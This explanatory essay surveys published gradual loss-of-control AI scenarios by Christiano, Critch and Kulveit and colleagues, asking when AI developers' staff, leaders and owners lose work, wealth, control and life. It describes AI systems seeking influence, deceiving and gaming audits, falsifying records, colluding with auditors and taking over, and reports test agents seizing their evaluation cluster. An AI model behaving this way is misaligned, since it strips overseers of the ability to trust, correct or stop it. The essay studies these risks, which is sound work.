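# What becomes of AI developers in published gradual loss-of-control scenarios

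## How to tell who loses what, and when, in an AI scenario

A gradual loss-of-control scenario describes how humans could lose the ability to steer their societies as artificial intelligence takes over more of their work and decisions. This happens over years, without a single decisive event to trigger it. The best-known examples include Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, two 2021 stories about an automated economy, and the narrative *AI 2027*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a general theory of how people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states.

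These scenarios usually describe what happens to humanity as a whole, which leaves open what happens to the people at AI developers. An AI developer is a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Its staff, leaders and owners might lose their work, their money, their say in decisions or their lives at different times from one another and from people outside the company, such as a nurse or a finance minister.

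### Takeover, gradual loss and power concentration

The more familiar AI catastrophe is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, often quickly and after a period of deception. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover and two other ways people could lose power. A group of humans might use AI to seize power from all other humans, or people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand and shape.

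Gradual loss of control is closest to that last possibility. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, nobody has to plot anything. Machines become better or cheaper than people at labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. Firms and governments feel pressure to switch, and those that do eventually displace those that refuse. A gradual scenario can still end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a build-up of lesser disruptions, involving many agents, that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

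A gradual loss of control can also involve scheming AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates the speed of the loss from the behaviour of the AI. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, while in passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Both kinds can be slow. The line between gradual scenarios and takeover stories is therefore blurry, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, classifies *AI 2027* as a sudden takeover even though its plot covers several years.

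Power concentration is the outcome in which most people lose influence while a small group of humans keeps or gains it. The leaders and owners of AI developers are the obvious candidates for that group. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate often centres on a few humans gaining power, but that people might instead hand much of it to AI systems. Which outcome occurs matters a great deal to those leaders and owners, but in the early years the two could look much the same from outside, since in both a few firms get very rich and most people lose influence.

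### Some vocabulary

An AI system is aligned when it does what its developer or user intends, and misaligned otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. A company could run entirely on aligned AI systems and still gradually come to act in ways that neither its customers nor its shareholders would choose.

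A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as profit is for value to customers. It stops working when someone optimizes hard for it. If a company pays a call centre for every call it closes, the staff will learn to close calls whether or not they have helped the caller.

Power-seeking is when an AI system acts to gain or keep influence for its own ends. Money, technology and similar resources help with a wide range of goals, so a system pursuing almost any goal has a use for more of them. Bales gives this as the standard reason to expect power-seeking, but personally doubts that AI will seek power insatiably.

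Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one years. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety of human-level and stronger AI, said in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that he expected years, not months, between the first automation of AI research and a full explosion in capability. If he is wrong and takeoff lasts only a few months, there would be little time between one group's loss and another's.

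### Four losses

A person in one of these scenarios can lose:

- useful work, when nobody needs their labour or judgement any longer, even if the job title survives
- income and wealth
- effective control, meaning the actual ability to change what happens
- life

At present the first three are linked, mostly through wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People who work have money to spend, and their spending largely decides what the economy produces. If AI does the work, wages no longer provide that link, and how a person fares depends on what else they have.

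Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from the more severe absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer through stock ownership, government redistribution or a basic income, while their share of influence shrinks. The economy looks healthy by the usual measures, yet more and more of its activity has nothing to do with what humans want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For instance, AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy nominally booms. Someone with a large holding in an AI developer is well protected against absolute disempowerment for as long as courts enforce ownership and the shares pay, but could still experience relative disempowerment.

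*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* contrasts the view that losing control is itself a harm, alongside financial loss and death, with the more common view that it is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. When comparing groups, it is useful to count lost control separately, because on the more common view an owner who is rich and safe but can no longer control anything has not yet lost anything.

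Bales instead divides the losses by kind of power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These categories are useful, but Bales defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a whole. If one human dictator still shapes the course of civilisation, humanity has kept some influence, however little everyone else has. The definition therefore cannot distinguish a world ruled by the head of an AI company from one with working elections, which is the difference at issue here.

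In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a definition that fits this purpose better. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. They also argue that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. A company's leaders could therefore lose control of events even if no AI takes over.

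### Keeping the vote and losing the company

Losses of control are easy to miss because titles and legal rights often stay the same. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A chief executive, a shareholder and a president all have formal authority, but they may not have real authority.

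Suppose a woman owns 60% of a freight company. For years her votes choose the board, and the board tells the managers what to do. Then the company hands its routing, pricing and hiring to AI systems because its rivals have done so. She still owns 60%, her dividends go up, and the law still lets her sack the board. But the reports she reads come from the same systems she is supposed to judge. Her votes no longer change how the company is run, because any board she appointed would have to keep those systems or lose the customers, and nobody left on the payroll could run the lorries without them.

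Chin and colleagues describe control as depending on a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The freight company's owner can still make decisions, but she cannot see what the company is really doing or intervene in it. She has therefore lost control of the company, even though she keeps her formal authority and is growing richer. She still controls her own life, since she can sell her shares and buy a vineyard, but whether that lasts depends on what happens to everyone else's freight companies.

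Whether a person who votes on a decision still controls it can be tested by asking what would have happened if she had voted the other way. The same question applies to a chief executive who approves an AI system's strategy, or a minister who approves a budget that no official fully understands.

### Whose losses

An AI developer's staff are its researchers, engineers and other workers. Its leaders are the chief executive, the other senior executives and the board, and its owners are the founders, investors and other shareholders. Staff sell their labour, so they stand to lose as soon as AI can do AI research. Owners could gain a lot from the same event. Leaders are somewhere in between, since they make decisions but their power depends on other people and machines carrying those decisions out.

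Their temptations differ too. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the choice facing a researcher who recognises the danger. If they quit, someone else probably destroys the world anyway. If they stay, they earn a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some fame and power for being on the winning team. They could get a bigger prize, something like ruling the Earth, only if their company wins the race and everyone survives. The companion also warns that explanations of this sort go too far, and many people in the industry may simply not believe the danger is real.

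Workers outside the AI developers can lose jobs and wages, and citizens can lose votes and rights. States can lose revenue and the ability to enforce their decisions, though as institutions they cannot die the way people do. A state can also keep both while its citizens lose out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

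These groups overlap. An engineer with stock options is both staff and owner, a founder often also leads the company, and the nurse's pension fund may hold a small stake in it. The same person can lose in one role and gain in another, so it helps to know which role a writer has in mind.

### Why the order matters

The common argument that AI developers will be careful because they would die along with everyone else is weaker if the harm reaches developers last or if they get rich first. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah gave this argument as one reason for his rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort by people focused on the long-term future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes an AI that maximises a company's revenue and might profit the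 company for some time before doing society obvious harm. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) considers a person who sees a 1% chance that a new model is the dangerous one. If they value humanity's future at less than ten times their own career, that risk matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project might set their career back further. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the shared catastrophe has no effect on each competitor's decision about when to deploy.

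### What a scenario is evidence of

In a good scenario, each step follows from the one before, given assumptions that a reader can find and dispute. This shows that the path is coherent, but not how likely it is. Added detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true, because every added event also has to happen.

Jedlička goes further and argues that the gradual scenarios are improbable as written. The ones he mainly criticises, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend present trends and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out most of the organised opposition and social conflict that new technologies have met in the past. He also stresses that people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off upheaval before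 the AI arrives. An angry public or a frightened government could then take control away from developers well before any machine did.

Jedlička's objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would weaken the resistance. That suggests opposition might fail, but falls well short of showing that it would. Still, the objection is about how likely the path is, and an improbable path could be coherent.

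Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers read each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, cite Christiano. The order of losses in a scenario may also come from the writer's starting assumptions. If a writer assumes that courts will keep enforcing share ownership whatever else changes, owners in that scenario will keep their wealth for a long time, but that is no evidence that real owners would.

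## Christiano's "What failure looks like": owners and leaders keep their titles and lose control

Paul Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that *Gradual Disempowerment* later built on. He thought AI was more likely to spread through companies, police forces and armies before anything went badly wrong than to take over suddenly. The developer has no special role in this scenario. He was arguing against the popular picture, in which the AI surprises its creators and the developer is the first to lose.

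The essay assumes that people fail to align AI, but Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Part I: getting what you can measure

Machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so it helps much more with goals that people can easily measure than with other goals. Christiano gives the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. But trial and error can't be used to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. As AI does more of the world's work, easily measured goals shape more of what happens.

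*What failure looks like* has four examples of proxies that work for a while and then fail:

- Corporations pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers. Eventually, this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable corporations, and some try to use the money to affect the world. Eventually, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.
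- Law enforcement aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. Eventually, it does this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators want laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually, the way to get them is to undermine people's ability to see the problems, and to tell ever more convincing stories about where the world is going.

The owners of an AI developer are investors, so the second example is the closest the essay comes to describing them. Suppose a woman has made a fortune from AI shares and wants to spend some of it on preventing pandemics. She hires AI advisers and keeps the ones whose work satisfies her. She can't inspect a hundred laboratories herself, so she judges the advisers by their reports. An adviser that writes persuasive reports will beat one that prevents pandemics, because prevention is slower and harder to show.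 She still owns her fortune, and her shares are still going up, but she may have lost effective control over what her money does. Christiano lists wealth on paper as easy to measure and effective control over resources as hard to measure.

Like the freight company's owner, she could still buy a vineyard, because she can walk around it and see whether it has any vines, but she can't buy an outcome she has no way of checking.

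Christiano writes that people "really will be getting richer for a while", which is a large part of why nobody stops the process. Intellectual elites can't tell whether things are going well or badly, because the early stages look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary mismanagement. They can reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many other people sense that something has gone wrong, but their attempts at reform are poorly aimed. Some states do slow the process, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

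At first, people can repair the damage by improving bad proxies or banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and repairing it requires trial and error by machines with measurable goals of their own. By then, millions of automated systems oppose any large-scale attempt to fix the problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared this to having delegated all the work to 100 billion employees. Anyone who wanted to undo the change would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could stop them.

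### Part II: systems that seek influence

In the essay's second part, Christiano adds AI systems that seek power, which he calls "influence-seeking". Training tries an enormous number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because developers deploy the systems that do. Developers therefore can't tell from its score whether it seeks influence or is just trying to do its job. Christiano didn't know how often such systems would arise, but found it very plausible that they would by default.

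Testing for good behaviour can backfire because it rewards systems for seeming well behaved. Once the systems can outthink the people checking them, developers have to automate the checking, and the automated checkers may start seeking influence too.

Early on, the influence-seekers make themselves useful by earning money for their owners, giving reasonable policy advice and trying to make people happy. Now and then one fails spectacularly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. But if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

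Eventually, society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. The trigger might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in. Frightened people make mistakes that add to the failures. The influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them.

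Christiano also describes a bloodless version. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, human control over them comes to depend on a complicated system. One day, military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. They panic and try to respond, but their response fails in the same way. They still have their ranks and offices. The chief executive of an AI developer could likewise order its systems to shut down and find that the order has no effect.

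### The order of losses

The essay gives no dates and doesn't single out AI companies, so readers have to infer their fate from what Christiano writes about investors, corporations and leaders.

Investors lose effective control first, while their wealth is still growing, and the wealth is in danger only once the influence-seekers stop cooperating. Political and military leaders also lose effective control before they lose anything else. A general finds out quickly because orders have no effect, while an investor with flattering advisers may never find out.

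Christiano hardly mentions executives. Their corporations stay profitable while turning to manipulation and theft, which suggests that the executives keep their jobs and pay. He doesn't say whether any of them chose these methods or could have prevented their use.

Christiano also doesn't mention unemployment or falling wages. Workers presumably get richer along with everyone else for a while. They lose control as citizens when policing and legislation stop serving them, at roughly the same stage as investors lose control. States that slow down become weaker economically and militarily, while those that continue lose control of their own institutions. Deaths come last for every group, in the destruction that follows the automation failure.

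The scenario is least clear about what happens to an AI developer's staff. They would probably be among the people who improve the proxies and check the systems, and Christiano expects that work to become too difficult for human reasoning. If so, they would lose useful work before the leaders and owners completely lost control of the company. It is unclear whether they would also lose their salaries.

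A developer's owners might understand the technology better than other investors and catch a dishonest adviser sooner. I expect this would at most delay their loss of control, since checking the advice eventually becomes too hard for everyone.

### Fast takeoff moves the problem inside the lab

Christiano's story depends on AI being widely used before things go wrong, which is less likely the faster AI improves. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to the popular picture of catastrophe, with the same basic problems "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world".

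This changes the order of events considerably. If a lab's researchers rely on AI systems to design experiments, report the results and check other AI systems, the reports could become misleading while the police, the army and most of the economy still depend on people. The developer's staff and leaders would then lose effective control before anyone else, while people in other work, such as nurses, still had their jobs. The owners would also miss most of the period in which everyone gets richer.

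They would not necessarily lose everything else first. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control and was far more capable than people would also endanger the nurse, and everyone could lose their wealth and lives at about the same time.

### Shulman and the robot armies

Some readers took the essay to mean that people would end up irrelevant but alive, which is how Dylan Matthews described Part I in an article for Vox. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled people. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems with the wrong goals would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome, and could then take everything people own.

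Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still endorsed the line about ignored military orders. But he didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I, because he thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people. For example, they could train systems to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. Those videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong.

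He did expect a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, because AI would by then be advancing extremely fast. He conceded that Part I was misleading about this. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone really cares what happened during 2048 and 2049.

"What failure looks like" on its own suggests a long, comfortable decline in which investors are rich and deluded. Christiano's reply suggests that owners may lose everything else only about a year after they lose control.

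Shulman doubted that the comfortable stage would be stable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation. If they could no longer undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could also imagine the outcome varying by country, with AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. What happens to a developer would then depend partly on where it is based.

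In a later clarification quoted by another commenter, Christiano said he considered the catastrophic versions of Part I a form of misaligned power-seeking, and considered power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. So an investor with dishonest advisers might still recover, as long as nothing is trying to stop her.

### Would people notice?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) questions whether Part I is likely enough to worry about, and appeals to historical precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a wide class of optimization problems solvable in practice. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended, which turned out to include 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar as an option, but the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after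 several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly.

The story illustrates how people usually deal with a bad proxy, and Christiano accepts that they will manage this for a while. But Dantzig could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was not a diet, while an investor reading a well-written report on pandemic prevention has no such obvious sign that something is wrong.

In the comments, Tobias Baumann objected that humans and their organisations already chase what is easy to measure and seek influence, and that societies usually keep this in check to some degree. He added that a sufficiently general AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not be weak at this, but said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. Rohin Shah somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning.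 Whether Shah is right matters a lot to owners, because an investor with a trustworthy AI adviser could find out what the others were doing.

Richard Ngo doubted Part II because the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could in theory all launch coups on the same day but don't. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be the fastest way for AI systems to gain more, for instance by seizing resources that humans own. In China's Warlord Era, many commanders turned on the existing order without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought such a catastrophe would be difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies to cause, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

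Wei Dai also suggested that influence-seekers who expected to get most of the universe anyway might not bother to dispossess humans. This is the best case for owners in the discussion. They would keep their fortunes indefinitely but have almost no say in the future.

When Ngo reread the essay later, he found it very vague. He couldn't tell from it whether AI systems would need to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, to make a failure irrecoverable, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. I think this is the most damaging criticism for anyone trying to work out who loses what, because an owner's prospects could be quite different in the two cases.

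### Christiano in November 2026

Four years after the essay, Christiano still expected AI to be widely deployed before a catastrophe. In the catastrophe that *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes as most likely, AI systems are running factories and most investment firms, and writing most code, before anything bad happens.

Christiano's timescale is now much shorter. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and of meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). His 2019 essay gave no timetable, and the years he used to illustrate it in the comments were around 2050.

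*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the lecture in full. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in control, and that Donald Trump would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly afterwards. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at roughly 50%, though he hopes the real figure is much lower and stresses that any number is subjective. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that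 by late November he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

The likely starting point has also changed. Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development itself. He expects large parts of that process to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). This is close to his 2019 remark that in a fast takeoff the trouble would begin inside the lab.

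A small version of this loss of control has already happened at OpenAI. AI agents the company was testing took over its cluster of computers running their evaluation, while life outside the company went on as usual. The incident also involved a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Christiano and Wiblin describe it as following almost the same arc as a takeover attempt, but without the ambition to take full control.

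Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He therefore has some formal authority over a developer, and he warns that its leaders could soon have little power beyond their formal authority. If he is right about the next three years, their investors will have little time to benefit from their wealth.

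## Two 2021 stories of an automated economy: Critch's production web and Christiano's reply

Executives hardly appear in Christiano's 2019 essay, but they have a larger part in two stories published a week apart in spring 2021, one of which includes the companies that make the AI. Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published the first on 31 March in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021). Critch was once an algorithmic stock trader, and his story is about companies that trade with one another too fast for people to follow. Christiano had drafted the other story some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. Critch and Christiano argued at length in the comments, largely about why the owners of automated companies would end up with nothing.

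### The production web

"Multipolar" means that no single AI system or company dominates. Critch tells the story in several variants, and the first goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies use it to build management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff without them.
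2. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes even chief executives. Companies that hold back fall behind.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another, and with factories that can build almost anything. Together they can keep going without any outside input, and Critch calls them the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies.
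4. Banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them.
5. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then everyone depends on the web and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humans die.

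Managers, including some chief executives, are therefore the first to lose useful work. Other workers follow within a few years, but they leave with very generous retirement packages and goods are very cheap, so at first they do not become poor. Boards keep effective control for longer, until the fourth step. Nobody dismisses them, and they presumably keep their formal authority to the end. The courts do not help, because under American antitrust law they mostly consider whether a company is harming consumers, and consumers are better off than ever.

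Shareholders don't appear in the story. They would presumably do very well during the boom and stop mattering at the fifth step, when the companies no longer need to please any human.

The AI developers in Critch's story make the management assistants, and their advantage over their customers is brief. One of the automated companies in the web builds an engineering version of the software, which can also upgrade the management assistant. After that, nobody needs the original developers' engineers. Critch doesn't say what happens to the developers next, but they face the same pressure to automate as everyone else, so they would probably make a lot of money from the tools and then lose control at about the same time as their customers.

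In the fastest variant, the developer disappears from the story even sooner. A fictional company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software on the first day, hoping to raise the value of its digital currency, and Critch never mentions the company again. Within five months, autonomous organisations built on the software have deals with almost every major company. Well-connected executives are among the few people who notice, but they have no time to organise opposition. Early in the second year, the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories.

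### Why the order hardly matters to Critch

Critch changed the order of events on purpose. In one variant, which also ends with everyone dead, coding assistants replace engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer, before the management software arrives. That order would be worse for an AI developer's staff, many of whom are engineers.

Critch attributes this to competition to produce more, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead along the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going. Likewise, if one developer refused to sell management assistants, its competitors would sell them instead.

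So the production web is poor evidence about whether managers or engineers would lose their work first. The boards' loss of control is a more robust result, since it happens in all three of the slower variants.

In one of these, governments try harder, demanding regular reports on what the companies and their banks spend money on and how this will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or become less significant. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

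### The 2023 version

Critch retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They sort society-wide risks from AI by who is accountable for them and put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is primarily accountable for the technology. They compare the production web to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later repaired the damage.

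In this version, the automated companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, goals the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. A board might find this hard to object to, since the company's last human chief executive had much the same goals.

The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people manage to shut the production web down but endure decades of economic hardship and perhaps famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence. Shareholders would lose most of their investment even in the best case, because saving humanity requires physically stopping the companies they own.

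In a separate story by Critch and Russell, an automated testing system at a developer called "X-corp" learns to attract users by getting existing users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one manages to bring in outside auditors. The auditors can't make sense of the system and find no fault, so the company keeps growing. The staff see the harm first but have no more control over it than the users do.

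### Christiano's story: everyone can see the results

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), society is more competent, alignment is harder, and the outcome is worse than Christiano expected. "Outer" means that the AI systems faithfully pursue the goals they were trained on, but those goals are wrong. He thought this kind of failure somewhat improbable, but it made for a simpler story.

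AI systems first run factories, warehouses and construction. Automated finance systems pay for giant computing clusters, robots build them, and AI designs the next generation of AI. Investors rush in for fear of missing out, and people make huge amounts of money. The US defence establishment is frightened, but its priority is to keep the boom going as fast as China's.

Soon people can't understand the factory designs or investment plans, so they judge them by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders and that customers like the products. Early failures include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and defending drones in a war game that let the enemy take a city after corrupting the communications that would have revealed it.

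People fix each of these by penalising any system whose fraud is discovered later, and by adding more cameras, satellites and auditors. The fixes work, but they also train the AI systems to make sure no problem ever gets reported. Unlike the investors in the 2019 essay, people here check the reports obsessively, but they lose control because machines build and run the checks.

Human chief executives keep their jobs. They decide what to delegate, and AI assistants supply talking points that let them sound as if they understand their companies. An AI developer's researchers probably fare worse, because AI is designing the new systems and monitoring them eventually becomes too sophisticated for humans to follow.

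The defence establishment and the AI safety community are the most worried. For a while, watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and this leads to real changes. But people can train an AI to find a frightening story about anything, and eventually nobody can tell which stories are true. Some automated auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but can't demonstrate it to humans.

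Some regulation succeeds, at least by every measure people have. When drones can kidnap and extort people without being traced to their owners, governments introduce rules and surveillance that make attacks traceable. States sign treaties against the worst offences. People can see that nobody is dying, but they don't know how any of this works. At an early stage they could still shut the economy down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

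Finally, the systems for detecting problems fail. Machines destroy or take over the sensors, seize the data centres, and falsify the records so that they show only perfect news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In Christiano's story, humans end up "either dead or totally disempowered", and he makes no exception for the rich or powerful.

The process takes roughly three years in the story. Christiano thought that was a bit fast and guessed between three and 30 years. He also doubted that society would be so well organised. In a messier version, theft by AI systems would be widespread and civilisation would collapse much earlier, leaving investors far less time to enjoy the boom.

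### Would an aligned AI warn its owner?

Christiano's main objection to the production web was that he couldn't see how the shareholders lost. If a company's AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, the company would still automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but it would give the proceeds to the shareholders. Competition explains why companies invest so much, but not why the owners never get anything back. An aligned automated chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

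Another commenter doubted that companies have this goal even today. They aim to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders, who also need other things, such as air to breathe.

Critch replied that the board would have given up those conversations already. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly, and each meeting keeps it closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will get worse from the board's point of view, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

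Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. An alignment score of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if small errors compound and nothing corrects them, and Critch doubted that nearly aligned systems would correct themselves.

Christiano considered a chief executive simply misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and he saw preventing this as the whole point of alignment research. He also thought competition was too weak to ruin owners who spent a little on staying alive. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, your share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps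 his case.

Carl Shulman, who had pressed Christiano about robot armies in 2019, argued that governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China, he said, had well over a third of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. They were few enough to strike a deal, and had avoided nuclear war for similar reasons. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control this century, until humanity died out.

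One commenter suggested that the disagreement came down to how much work the check-ins would take. If a small team could realign a company's AI in a couple of days, but competition made even that too slow, the problem would look like Critch's. If realigning the AI took as much work as training it, the problem would look more like Christiano's. Rohin Shah thought both problems contributed, and that fixing either would make the stories much less plausible.

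Critch's answer explains how a board could lose track of its company. It doesn't really explain why a loyal chief executive would stay silent as the water ran out, since a warning takes very little time. But a warning may not be enough, because an owner with a perfectly honest adviser still can't make other companies slow down. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on something like Shulman's governments to restrain them. If Critch is right, a developer could sell well-aligned AI to every customer and still lose control along with them. The argument resumed in 2025, this time about the leaders of AI companies.

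### Critch's forecast: control first, death a decade later

By October 2024, Critch thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level systems and die out as a result. It gives another 50% chance that people keep control at first but gradually cede it and die out, which he calls extinction by industrial dehumanization. He places 80% of that second risk, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

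In Critch's story, everyone dies a decade or so after humans lose control, much later than the year or so Christiano had suggested in the discussion of his 2019 essay. The delay leaves time for some people to benefit. Critch expects 1–10% of humans to accept the change willingly and to gain power from it until AI replaces them too. Some of them would care more about their own goals than about humanity, and others would welcome machines as our successors. Critch also estimates that 1–10% of the people who build AI are already comfortable with causing human extinction. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are weak evidence of what they would do if they ran a company.

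This forecast changes Critch's side of the argument with Christiano. The AI in it may fully obey its owners, and warning them would be useless because they already know what is coming and don't mind. A commenter objected that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder task is convincing them that it is coming. Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as farming and healthcare, and he co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

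### Robots that pay dividends

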